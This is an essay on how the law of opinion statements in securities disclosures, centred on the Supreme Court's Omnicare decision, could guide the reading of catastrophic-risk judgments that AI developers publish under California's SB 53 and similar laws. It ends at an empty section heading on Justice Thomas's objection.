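# Opinion Statements in Corporate Disclosures as a Model for Risk Judgments in AI Safety Frameworks

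## Statements about risk in AI safety frameworks and the law of opinions

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models. In them, the companies report facts, such as which tests they ran, and state conclusions, such as that the risk of a catastrophe from a new model is acceptably low. A conclusion of this kind is an opinion statement, which expresses a view without claiming to be certain. American courts have long had to decide when an opinion can mislead people, often in disputes over what companies tell people buying their shares. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). The Court held that an honest opinion in a securities filing is not false merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how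 it formed the opinion.

AI developers now face a similar problem, because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws against false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The question is whether a developer's opinion about risk also implies something about which tests the developer ran, whom it consulted and what it knew when it wrote.

### What developers publish

A safety framework describes how a developer assesses, limits and manages catastrophic risk from its models. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and twenty leading companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS compared those commitments with eight other bills, codes and proposals and found four duties in all of them: write a framework, publish it, assess the risks of each model, and take measures to reduce them.

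California made the practice a legal obligation through Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2026. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable public accountability. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

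The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework and comply with it. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and its review before release. Each developer chooses its own thresholds. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

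The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

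A transparency report, by contrast, covers one model. The developer publishes it before or when it releases the model, often as part of a longer document called a system card, which *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* in California expressly allows. Every developer above the computing threshold must list basic information, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

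A risk judgment is a developer's stated conclusion about how large a risk is or whether it is acceptable. The developer usually picks a threshold, tests the model against it, adds safeguards, and then states this conclusion in a sentence or two about the danger it thinks remains.

Outsiders have few ways to check that sentence. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It reports confidentially to a state office on risks from its own internal use of models. The public cannot get the contents of incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the arrangement as one that trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage the risk and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Everyone else has to rely largely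 on the developer's statement, so it matters what they may fairly take it to mean.

### Four kinds of sentence

Sentences in the same system card can need different kinds of checking. A developer might write, "We will test every new model before release." This is a promise about future conduct, so readers can't judge it true or false when it appears and must wait to see whether the developer keeps it. "We ran these tests in March" is a statement of fact, which an investigator with access to the developer's records could check quickly.

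"We believe the risk is acceptably low" and "We believe we followed our framework" are both opinion statements, the first about risk and the second about compliance. Even an investigator with every relevant record might be unable to determine whether they are true.

In practice, a sentence often combines these kinds. For example, "We believe the risk is acceptably low because outside experts tested the model and found no dangerous capability" is a risk judgment with an embedded fact, a checkable claim that the developer offers as its reason. If no outside expert tested the model, that claim is false even if the judgment is sound. Without "we believe", the judgment sounds like a report of fact, but it is no easier to verify.

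### Why risk and compliance are hard to verify

Risk judgments are hard to check, partly because nobody can observe the true probability of a rare catastrophe, and experience reveals it very slowly. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, ten years will pass without one about 99 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 in 100, ten years will still pass without one about 90 percent of the time. A clean record over a decade therefore does little to distinguish the two cases. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, from the record alone, would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe under unchanged conditions. No model will stay in service that long, and its successor is a different system.

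A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, since it is ten times as likely in any given year at the higher risk as at the lower one. But it would not prove the developer wrong, because events with a 1 in 1,000 chance sometimes happen.

Evaluators can test whether a model gives useful answers to questions about making a pathogen, which helps in judging the risk but doesn't measure the probability of mass deaths. To estimate that probability, someone also has to estimate how many people would try to make one, how often the safeguards would fail, and how many of those who got past them would fail at a later step. Some philosophers doubt that a one-off event has a true probability at all. They think a probability expresses how confident a person ought to be, given certain evidence. If they are right, a claim that the risk is low is hard to separate from the evidence the speaker had, so readers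 have a reason to care about how the speaker investigated the risk as well as what the speaker concluded.

Calling a risk "acceptable" also involves a value judgment. Two people can agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and disagree about whether anyone should run that risk. Their answers will depend on how they value the model's benefits, who receives them, and who would bear the harm, so further testing would not resolve the disagreement. The California Legislature defined how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic, but it set no probability above which a developer must hold a model back. A developer can make the term more precise by defining "acceptable" in its framework, for instance as staying below a stated capability threshold. Readers can then check whether the model stayed below the threshold, though whether the threshold was sensible remains partly a value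 judgment.

Judgments of compliance are somewhat easier to assess than judgments of risk. A statement such as "we believe we followed our framework" rests largely on ordinary facts, such as whether the required review took place. But if the framework calls for "adequate" safeguards or "appropriate" expert input, the developer has to decide whether what it did was enough, and reasonable people could differ. A court could still, in principle, interpret the document, look at the conduct and reach an answer, as courts do with contracts. It has no comparable way to find out how likely a catastrophe was. The company in *Omnicare* also made a judgment of compliance when it wrote that it believed its contracts were lawful.

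### How securities law describes a misleading statement

The rules from *Omnicare* are part of the law on share offerings. Before a company sells securities to the public, it must file a registration statement with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. This document contains prescribed information about the company and the security, and the company may add other facts or opinions. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contains an untrue statement of material fact or omits a material fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

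A fact is material when there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This idea is easy enough to apply to a system card in extreme cases, if we replace the investor with a reader worried about catastrophe. A failed safeguard test for biological weapons would almost certainly matter to that reader, while a mistake in the list of languages a model can handle rarely would.

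A half-truth is a statement that is literally accurate but misleads because of what it leaves out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing on the subject and the silence has no particular meaning. In the Court's illustration, quoted by SCOTUSblog, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, and commits a pure omission if he says nothing about it. A developer that lists four safety tests its model passed, but leaves out a fifth that the model failed, also tells a half-truth.

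Courts decide whether a statement misleads by asking how a hypothetical reasonable investor would understand it. Neither the company's intent nor one careless buyer's assumption settles the question. The reasonable investor knows that "we believe" signals some doubt, and reads a statement in light of the hedges and disclaimers around it and the customs of the industry. It is less obvious which reader a safety framework should be judged by. Customers, researchers and public officials all use these documents, as do, indirectly, the people whom a catastrophe would harm, and these groups may expect different things of a developer.

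### Three readings of a risk judgment

Such a reader could take the sentence "We believe the risk is acceptably low" in three ways. On the sincerity reading, it conveys only that the developer holds this belief, so it misleads only if the people responsible for it privately thought the risk was too high.

The basis reading adds a claim about the grounds for the belief, meaning the inquiry the developer made and what it knew when it stated its opinion. A reader who takes the sentence this way assumes that the developer made the kind of inquiry one would expect before such a statement, and that the conclusion fairly fits what the developer knew. Both assumptions can be true even if the developer was wrong or had some evidence against its conclusion.

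On the guarantee reading, the sentence conveys that the judgment is correct and the risk really is acceptably low.

Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, show how far these readings can diverge. Both publish the sentence and believe it. Alder ran one automated test over a weekend and consulted no one who knows about biological weapons. Birch tested for three months, brought in outside specialists, and weighed the objections of two who disagreed before reaching its view. A year later, someone uses Birch's model in an attack that kills sixty people, while nothing goes wrong with Alder's. On the sincerity reading, neither company misled anyone. On the basis reading, Alder probably did, since most readers would expect more than a weekend's work behind such a statement, and Birch did not, despite the deaths. The guarantee reading nearly reverses that result, because Birch appears to be at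 fault and Alder does not, although neither outcome shows with any certainty how large the risk was.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement always implies that the issuer sincerely holds it, in some contexts also implies that the issuer has a basis for it, and never guarantees that it is correct.

Courts need not apply that approach to AI. *Omnicare* interpreted a federal statute written to protect investors, whereas California's ban has its own wording, including an exemption for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, as noted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The approach is also difficult to apply in practice, because under the basis reading, what a statement conveys depends on the inquiry people expect behind it. When a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, most people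 roughly expect that it consulted a lawyer. They have no equally familiar expectation when a developer says it believes its model is unlikely to contribute to fifty deaths.

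## How courts treated opinions before 2015

Long before Congress passed any securities law, courts were deciding what basis people could expect an opinion to have, mostly in disputes between buyers and sellers. They started from the rule that opinions were not actionable, meaning that nobody could sue over them. A buyer could recover his losses if the seller lied about a fact, such as the age of a roof, but he was expected to judge for himself when the seller only gave an opinion.

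The *Restatement of Torts* (1938), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, justified the rule by saying that ordinary people are competent to form their own opinions and so should not rely on other people's. In *Oltmer v. Zamora* (1981), the Appellate Court of Illinois described a typical application from eight years earlier. The owners of a dance studio, hoping to sell a customer lessons, had told him that he had great potential as a dancer. The judges held that this statement was not factual enough to count as fraud.

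Courts made exceptions. A speaker who gave an opinion he did not hold had lied about a fact, his own state of mind. Patients could rely on a doctor's opinion because they had a relationship of trust, and customers could rely on a jeweler's opinion of a diamond because the jeweler spoke as an expert.

Courts also looked at how much each side knew. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Public Citizen, Inc., in Support of Respondents* (Nelson, Zieve and Levy, 2014), filed for a consumer group that backed the investors in *Omnicare*, quotes a 1918 decision in which the judges would treat a chemist's opinion of a compound very differently if he gave it to a layman than if he gave it to another chemist who had every chance to examine it. In *McNabb v. Thomas* (1951), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said more generally that a statement that would not be actionable between equals may become so when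 one party is inexperienced or ignorant and the other has superior knowledge.

### The most desirable tenant

The classic explanation of why unequal knowledge matters comes from an English case, *Smith v. Land and House Property Corp.* (1884). Smith put a hotel up for auction and told bidders that its tenant, Frederick Fleck, was "a most desirable tenant". The Land and House Property Corporation agreed to buy it. According to isurv's *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation*, a case note for surveyors, Fleck had paid his March rent only in small amounts and under pressure, and he had not paid his midsummer rent by the time of the auction. He later went into liquidation. The company refused to complete the purchase, and Smith sued to make it do so.

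Lord Justice Bowen rejected the defense that "most desirable" was only Smith's opinion, which would have left the company with no obvious excuse for backing out of the sale. He reasoned that where both sides know the facts equally well, one side's opinion doesn't matter to the other. But when the person who knows the facts best gives an opinion, he very often "impliedly states that he knows facts which justify his opinion". A landlord knows how his tenant has behaved, while a bidder knows little or nothing about it. Smith had therefore asserted, at the least, that nothing had happened between him and Fleck to make Fleck an unsatisfactory tenant. Fleck's rent record showed that this was false, and the Court of Appeal refused to enforce the sale.

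Bowen did not read the phrase as a guarantee that Fleck would keep paying, so Fleck's later insolvency did not make it false. If Fleck had paid promptly up to the auction and become insolvent the week after, Smith would presumably have won. This is very close to the basis reading of a risk judgment, because Bowen's argument depended on what Smith knew when he spoke, not on whether he privately thought well of his tenant.

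### The two assertions in section 539

American lawyers put the same idea into section 539 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which dates from the 1970s. It applies when someone gives an opinion about facts that he has not disclosed and that the listener does not otherwise know. If it is reasonable to do so, the listener may take the opinion to imply one of two things:

- that the facts known to the speaker are not incompatible with the opinion; or
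- that the speaker knows facts sufficient to justify forming it.

The difference matters most when the speaker knows very little. Suppose a landlord who leaves everything to an agent and has never seen the rent book calls his tenant reliable. He knows nothing incompatible with that opinion, so he has not misled anyone who took him to imply only that. But a listener who expected him to have some grounds for the opinion would be disappointed, because he has none. Alder, the invented developer with the weekend test, is in much the same position, since it may have had no evidence of danger only because it hardly looked.

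The drafters' illustration nearly matches the facts of *Smith*. A seller who calls a long-term tenant a good one commits fraud if he knows that the tenant has rarely paid except under pressure of legal proceedings. The drafters also thought it important whether the listener believes that the speaker has an adverse interest, and they noted that sellers habitually exaggerate. But an opinion is particularly likely to imply a claim when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks. In that case, a speaker who never investigated may be liable for not saying so.

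*Oltmer* illustrates the rule. A couple new to the area bought a house whose south side was 13 to 15 inches higher than its north side. By the couple's account, the real estate agent had called the builder "very reputable" and one of the best in the area, although she knew that he had never built anything before. Even vague praise like this is hard to reconcile with a builder's having no previous buildings. The agent also did not disclose that she was the aunt of the builder's wife. When the husband said during a viewing that he felt he was walking uphill, she told him that he could not be, because the house was new. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the trial judge ruled for the agent and her firm. The Appellate Court of Illinois quoted section 539 and ordered a new trial.

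To prove that an unfounded opinion was fraud under Illinois law, however, the buyers still had to show that the agent knew or believed her statement was untrue, or made it in culpable ignorance of whether it was true. This requirement concerns how blameworthy the speaker was, which is separate from what her opinion implied. Section 11 largely removes such a requirement in claims against companies that issue shares.

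Judges reasoned similarly about defamation. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), which Nelson and colleagues discuss at length, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to exempt a statement from libel law merely because the writer put "in my opinion" in front of it. Someone who writes "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that he knows facts showing that Jones told an untruth.

Authorities disagreed about how often an opinion implied the stronger of the two assertions, that the speaker knew facts justifying the opinion. The leading treatise, *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, reported that courts had very often found this implication, especially if the speaker claimed special knowledge. Others, including Justice Antonin Scalia in *Omnicare*, thought the common law had confined it to a few special cases.

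### Forecasts and the safe harbor of 1979

A company selling shares knows far more about its business than the buyers do, much as Smith knew more about Fleck. Yet for decades, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibited forecasts, one of the most useful kinds of opinion, in company filings. According to the SEC's *Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (1994), the ban lasted until the early 1970s because the agency considered forecasts inherently unreliable and feared that unsophisticated investors would give them too much weight. An internal study in 1969 acknowledged that most investment decisions rest on estimates of future earnings, but still recommended keeping the ban.

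In 1973, after hearings with 53 witnesses, the SEC decided to begin allowing voluntary forecasts. Companies then needed some assurance that investors would not sue whenever a forecast proved wrong. In 1977, an advisory committee proposed protecting companies from liability for forecasts made in good faith and with a reasonable basis.

The committee wanted investors to bear the burden of proving that a forecast lacked a basis or was not made in good faith. The SEC worried that this burden "could be insurmountable", presumably because the company holds the evidence, and proposed an alternative that would require the company to show that its forecast had a basis and was made in good faith. Critics replied that this alternative would discourage the forecasts the SEC hoped to encourage, and might be worse than having no rule.

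By 1979 the SEC had adopted Rule 175, which largely followed the critics' position, according to FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a forecast covered by the rule is not fraudulent unless someone shows that the company made or repeated it "without a reasonable basis" or disclosed it "other than in good faith".

Because of the "or" in that sentence, a company loses its protection if either element is missing. A chief executive who sincerely believes a revenue forecast but guessed the figure is acting in good faith without a reasonable basis. One who publishes a well-supported forecast while privately expecting much worse has a reasonable basis but is not acting in good faith. If both elements are present, the forecast keeps its protection however badly it turns out. Legislators in California and New York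 later paired good faith with reasonableness in much the same way when they exempted some statements by AI developers.

Rule 175 does not define a reasonable basis, but the SEC's guidance from the same period called for outside review, reasonable ranges, stated assumptions, cautionary language and a record of how accurate the company's earlier projections had been as good practice. Readers of AI system cards might want much the same things.

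But the rule covers only management's plans, statements about future economic performance, projections of items such as revenue and dividends, and the assumptions behind all of these. A company's opinion that its existing contracts are lawful is not a forecast, so the courts had to work out the law themselves for statements like the one in *Omnicare*.

### Directors who did not believe what they wrote

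In *Virginia Bankshares, Inc. v. Sandberg* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with the simplest kind of deceptive opinion, one the speaker does not believe. A bank's directors had asked shareholders to vote for a merger, saying it offered a high value for their shares. A shareholder sued under section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which bars false and misleading statements in requests for shareholders' votes. The jury found for her, and the Court took the verdict to mean that the directors had not believed what they wrote.

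Such a statement could be false even though "high" has no exact meaning. The directors had misreported what they thought, and they had also told shareholders something about the shares. As Nelson and colleagues point out, the Court held that people reasonably take conclusory words in a commercial setting to rest on a factual basis, and that the words mislead without one. Whether the price was high depended on provable matters such as the bank's assets and its actual and potential operations, so a shareholder could attack the statement with ordinary evidence about these.

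The Court then decided that directors who lied about their own beliefs were liable only if the opinion was also false or misleading about its subject. A director might think a price is poor, tell shareholders it is good, and turn out by accident to be right. He has lied, but the shareholders have received a good price. The Court would not hold him liable, because such an accident was unlikely to hurt anyone and lawsuits about a director's "unclean heart" might simply be vexatious.

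This left honest directors in an uncertain position. The Court had expressly confined its discussion to opinions that the speakers did not hold, so it did not decide how to treat a sincere opinion that was wrong or had no factual basis. Lawyers could cite the decision for different answers. Its passage about a factual basis resembles Bowen's view, while its attention to disbelief could suggest that only sincerity mattered.

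### The appeals courts divide

Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether investors suing under Section 11 over an opinion had to show that the speaker disbelieved it when giving it. In *Fait v. Regions Financial Corp.* (2011), the Second Circuit held that they did, so investors had no claim if the company was sincere but mistaken.

*Omnicare* reached the Supreme Court from the Sixth Circuit. Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. Pension funds that had bought its shares alleged that it was taking illegal kickbacks from drug manufacturers. The funds disclaimed any allegation of fraud, as Section 11 allowed, but this meant that they could not satisfy a test that required the company to have disbelieved its own opinion. A federal district court in Kentucky dismissed the case in 2012 because the funds had not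 alleged that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. The Sixth Circuit reversed in 2013. It accepted that the company had expressed an opinion, but held that the funds needed to allege only that the opinion was "objectively false".

Each rule has merit. Congress wrote Section 11 so that investors would not have to prove what anyone was thinking, and requiring them to prove disbelief brings that burden back for every sentence that starts with "we believe". But a company that uses those words is admitting it may be wrong, and the Sixth Circuit's rule gave that admission little weight.

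An example the U.S. Supreme Court later used illustrates the conflict. A chief executive writes in a registration statement that she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor released a sharper one a month earlier. Investors who sue in New York lose because she believed what she wrote, while those who sue in Kentucky have a claim for a false statement because she was wrong.

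Neither result depends on how hard she looked. Under the Second Circuit's rule, she is not liable on that claim even if she never opened a rival's catalog. Under the Sixth Circuit's rule, she can be liable even if her staff searched diligently and missed the new model. In effect, the Second Circuit had adopted the sincerity reading and the Sixth Circuit the guarantee reading. The guarantee reading is at least workable for televisions, because anyone can measure their resolution, but it would be nearly useless for the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

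Neither rule depended on Bowen's question of whether the speaker knew facts that justified the opinion. Several appeals courts had discussed asking it in securities cases, but the Tenth Circuit remarked in 2014 that it was difficult to find many courts that had held an issuer liable on that ground. The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in 2015, under Section 11's provision on misleading omissions.

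## The Omnicare decision of 2015

The case concerned two sentences in the registration statement that Omnicare, the largest U.S. pharmacy provider for nursing home residents, filed for a sale of shares in December 2005. In the first, Omnicare said it believed that its pharmacy practices and its arrangements with healthcare providers and drug suppliers were "in compliance with applicable federal and state laws". In the second, it said it believed that its contracts with drug manufacturers were "legally and economically valid arrangements" that brought value to the healthcare system and patients.

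Under some of those contracts, manufacturers paid Omnicare rebates. On the same page as the first sentence, Omnicare told investors that several states had taken action against manufacturers for offering payments to pharmacies that dispensed their drugs, and that others might later interpret the law differently than it did. Next to the second sentence, it noted that the federal government had expressed "significant concerns" about some rebates, and that Omnicare's business might suffer if the rebates stopped.

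According to Omnicare's *10Q Q2 2015* (2015), a quarterly report to the SEC, investors first sued in February 2006. They accused the company of fraud, partly over its accounting and its substitution of generic drugs. By 2009, the courts had dismissed the fraud claims but let a claim under Section 11 continue. In 2011, the investors filed a new complaint that focused on kickbacks, which they linked to three companies Omnicare had acquired, its contracts with two suppliers, and its pharmacist consulting services.

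The pension funds relied on lawsuits that the federal government had brought against Omnicare after the share sale. They argued that the two sentences were false because Omnicare was breaking anti-kickback laws, and that Omnicare had omitted facts investors needed. They also said that none of its officers and directors had "possessed reasonable grounds" for the opinions. Most of these allegations were general, but the funds specifically alleged that one of Omnicare's attorneys had warned that a particular contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability under the anti-kickback laws.

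The funds had disclaimed any allegation of fraud, so the justices had to treat Omnicare's opinion as sincere and decide whether stating it could still break the law.

### When an opinion is an untrue statement of fact

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices. She began with the first clause of Section 11, which covers untrue statements of material fact. The funds argued that a company that writes "we believe we are following the law" is also telling investors that it is following the law, so the sentence is false if the company is breaking the law.

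Kagan rejected this argument by comparing "the coffee is hot" with "I think the coffee is hot". Someone who says the second admits that the coffee may not be hot. Congress had made companies liable for untrue statements "of fact", and Kagan read those words as excluding opinions that turn out to be wrong. The chief executive who doesn't know about a rival's sharper television is liable if she states as fact that hers has the highest resolution on the market. If she writes "I believe" first, her statement is true, because she did believe it.

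An opinion can still violate this clause in two ways. First, the speaker may not hold it. If the chief executive says she believes her televisions are the sharpest but knows they only come second, she has misstated a fact about what she believes. Second, the opinion may contain a false statement of fact. If she says she believes her televisions are the sharpest because the company uses a patented technology that its competitors cannot get, and the company has no such technology, she has made an untrue statement of fact even if she sincerely holds the opinion.

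A footnote carries over the exception from *Virginia Bankshares* for a speaker who thinks she is lying but turns out to be right.

The funds could use neither route, because they had said they were not accusing Omnicare of dishonesty, and its two sentences contained no supporting facts that could be false. All nine justices agreed that the funds had no claim under the first clause. Kagan said the clause was not an invitation to "Monday morning quarterback" a company's opinions, meaning to second-guess them with hindsight. The Sixth Circuit had therefore been wrong to treat a statement of opinion as a guarantee that the opinion was correct.

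### How a sincere opinion can mislead

Omnicare argued that a sincere opinion cannot mislead, whatever the speaker leaves out, because no reasonable person takes a pure opinion to convey anything beyond the speaker's state of mind. It also argued that the second clause of Section 11, on misleading omissions, applies only to statements of fact. Kagan rejected the second argument because Congress had limited the first clause to statements "of a material fact" but wrote only "statements" in the omissions clause, which includes opinions.

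Justice Kagan thought Omnicare's broader argument had "more than a kernel of truth". Investors notice the words "we believe", especially in a registration statement, which they expect a company to have worded carefully. So a company that says "we believe X" does not mislead them merely by omitting a fact that shows X is untrue. But depending on the circumstances, investors may also take an opinion to convey something about how the company formed it.

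Kagan's main example is the bare sentence "We believe our conduct is lawful." An investor knows that legal opinions can prove wrong, but probably expects this one to rest on a meaningful legal inquiry rather than intuition. Even if the executives sincerely believed the sentence, it could therefore mislead investors if the company had never consulted a lawyer. Investors also expect an opinion to fit reasonably well with what the company knows, so a sincere statement could also mislead them if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite, or if the company knew that the federal government took the opposite view.

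The chief executive may likewise sincerely believe that her company's televisions are the sharpest, even if she has never looked at competitors' specifications or industry analysts have just told her about a better one. Her sincerity would not protect her from a claim under the omissions clause.

A court applying this approach has four questions to answer:

1. What would a reasonable investor, reading the opinion in context, infer about the company's inquiry or knowledge?
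2. What inquiry did the company actually make, and what did it know?
3. Did the company leave out facts that conflict with the investor's inference?
4. Were those facts material?

The company's intentions do not matter to any of these questions. A thin inquiry is also not unlawful in itself. A company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful, but no lawyer has reviewed it" has no better basis for its opinion than one that omits the second clause, but its readers will not assume that it consulted a lawyer.

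Kagan supported this approach with the common law, including *Smith* and section 539, and with the purpose of the statute. Congress wanted companies to tell investors the whole truth. A company can put "we believe" in front of almost any conclusion, and investors can rarely prove that the company didn't believe what it said. If sincerity were the only test, she reasoned, companies could fill registration statements with opinions at little risk of liability under Section 11.

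### What a company may leave out

The decision does not require companies to disclose every fact that counts against an opinion. Kagan imagined a company that says it believes a practice is lawful after six senior lawyers have approved it and one junior lawyer has expressed doubts. The company need not disclose those doubts, even if they prove correct. Investors know that people often form opinions by weighing conflicting facts.

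This example and the earlier one, in which a company ignores its lawyers' contrary advice, are easy cases, and many real disagreements fall between them. For example, the lone dissenter might be the only specialist in the field, or the lawyers might have split four to three. Kagan gave no formula for such cases, but she told the lower court to consider the expertise and status of the attorney who had warned Omnicare.

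Investors also expect more inquiry behind a specific opinion than a general one. If the chief executive says "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse," they will assume that somebody counted them, or at least checked the records. If she says she believes the company has enough stock to meet demand, they will assume less investigation. A precise figure can therefore expose a company to more risk than a vague assurance if the company hasn't done the work the figure suggests.

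The kind of document matters too. Kagan thought investors were right not to expect "baseless, off-the-cuff judgments" in a formal filing such as a registration statement, though they might expect them in ordinary conversation.

Investors also consider the surrounding text and industry custom, so an omission that would make a sentence misleading on its own may not mislead in the full document. Kagan noted that in some circumstances investors might be satisfied if a company had relied on regulators' advice or consistent industry practice when it judged its conduct lawful. Her example of a company that had not consulted a lawyer therefore does not mean that every company must consult one.

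The last limit is that investors' complaints must identify particular material facts about what the company did or did not investigate, or what it knew, and explain why leaving them out made the opinion misleading. It is not enough to allege that the opinion was wrong, that the company failed to reveal its basis, or that the company lacked reasonable grounds. Kagan called meeting this requirement "no small task for an investor". It is especially hard because the relevant facts are usually inside the company, and plaintiffs generally cannot demand internal documents until a judge has let the case proceed. Until then, they may have to rely on former employees, leaks or, as in *Omnicare*, lawsuits by the government.

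### Two ways to avoid misleading investors

Omnicare warned that any test based on a company's grounds for its opinions would be "hopelessly amorphous". It predicted that companies facing unpredictable and possibly massive liability would stop sharing their opinions, and investors would lose useful information.

Kagan answered that Congress, not the courts, had made this policy choice, and that judges routinely decide what a reasonable person would think. She saw no evidence that liability for misleading facts had stopped companies from disclosing facts, or that the common law had stopped merchants from praising their goods. Sellers, she reasoned, have a strong incentive to keep promoting what they sell. She considered it a benefit if the decision discouraged misleading opinions.

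She also said that companies could protect themselves by disclosing the basis of an opinion or by making clear how tentative it is. Omnicare might have written, for example, that outside lawyers had reviewed its ten largest supply contracts in May and found no violation. Investors would then know what the company had done. But the statement would contain an embedded fact, so the company would be liable under the first clause if no review had taken place. Omnicare could instead have written that it had not yet reviewed the contracts and that its view was preliminary. This would be safer but less reassuring to prospective investors.

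### Not every opinion implies a reasonable basis

Lawyers often summarize *Omnicare* as holding that an opinion in a registration statement must have a reasonable basis. On the day of the decision, the law firm Stites & Harbison told clients in *Supreme Court Applies "Reasonable" Basis Test in Clarifying Liability* (2015) that such an opinion could lead to liability "only if the speaker lacked any reasonable basis in fact".

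Under Omnicare, having a reasonable basis for an opinion is neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid liability under Section 11. An insincere opinion can violate Section 11 even if there are good grounds for it, unless it is also correct. A company with some reasonable basis can still mislead investors if they would expect a more thorough inquiry or if the company conceals serious contrary advice. A company with almost no basis can avoid misleading investors by saying so. Justice Kagan wrote only that a reasonable investor "may, depending on the circumstances" take an opinion to convey facts about its basis, so courts must determine what a particular sentence implies before asking whether the company's conduct matched it.

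A sincere opinion can still mislead by omission under the second clause. WLF's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a summary by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief on Omnicare's side, describes the Court as holding that officers who say they believe their company complies with the law make a false statement only if they do not believe it. That is accurate for a pure opinion, but only under the first clause.

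The difference between Kagan's rule and the usual summary is fairly small for registration statements, because she thought investors expect considered judgments in them. The difference could be much larger for a press interview or a casual remark, where people may expect the speaker to have done little or no investigation.

### Justice Scalia's objection

Justice Scalia agreed with Kagan about the first clause and about sending the case back, but he thought she read far too much into ordinary opinions. In his reading, the majority allowed investors to expect a reasonable basis for every opinion in a registration statement unless the company clearly disclaimed one. He found it "strange" to think that a company writing "we believe our conduct is lawful" has told anyone it conducted a meaningful legal investigation. A director might have reached that view from experience, industry practice or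 talking to regulators.

Scalia distinguished the topics that a registration statement must cover from those a company volunteers. He accepted that investors may assume careful research behind required information, such as how much cash the company has or how many shares it has issued, because managers are experts on it. But no company would write that it "believes" it has $5,000,000 in cash. Omnicare did not have to say whether it complied with every law. He argued that when managers volunteer an opinion on such a subject and add "we believe", they signal that the subject is outside their expertise.

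Scalia's deeper objection would apply even if the company were an expert on everything it wrote about. People who agree that an opinion implies a reasonable investigation may honestly disagree about how much investigation is reasonable, so a court has to decide whether to apply the speaker's view or the listener's. Kagan used the investor's expectations as the standard. Scalia thought this misunderstood why people consult experts, because a client who asks a lawyer for advice also relies on the lawyer to decide how much research the question needs.

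In Scalia's view, a lawyer who gives advice after research he considers inadequate has misrepresented something. If the lawyer considers the research adequate but no competent lawyer would, he may be liable for malpractice, but he has not misrepresented anything. Scalia concluded that an expert who gives an opinion implies that he believes it, that he believes his basis is sufficient, and that he is not certain. He feared that under the majority's test, investors could always complain, when an opinion proved wrong, that the investigation had not been "objectively adequate".

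He also mocked the advice that companies make their tentativeness clear, arguing that "in my estimation" already does that. He wondered whether they would now have to write "In my highly tentative estimation".

Kagan replied in a footnote. She agreed that the common law gave weight to expertise, but thought this supported her side, because a company knows far more about its own business, including its legal problems, than an ordinary investor does. She also accused Scalia of bringing back an intent requirement that Congress had removed. He relied on common-law rules that made a speaker liable for a misunderstanding only if he intended it, while under Section 11 even an innocent omission can create liability. Scalia answered that he had cited those rules only to show whose idea of a reasonable basis a listener assumes, a question that remains even when intent is irrelevant.

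The disagreement between Kagan and Scalia matters most when a company's standards are unusually low. Suppose a company has hundreds of complicated contracts, and its only lawyer spends an afternoon skimming a few of them. The managers sincerely think this is enough and announce that they believe the contracts are lawful. Scalia would say they have misled nobody, while Kagan would say they may have, if investors would expect a more serious review. Scalia's rule would favor these managers over others who reviewed every contract but privately felt they should have done more. The client in Scalia's example can also sue a careless lawyer for malpractice, whereas a buyer of shares has no such claim against the company.

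But Kagan's rule requires a company to predict what investors will assume about the work behind its opinions, and she did not explain how a court should proceed when investors have no settled expectations.

### Justice Thomas's objection

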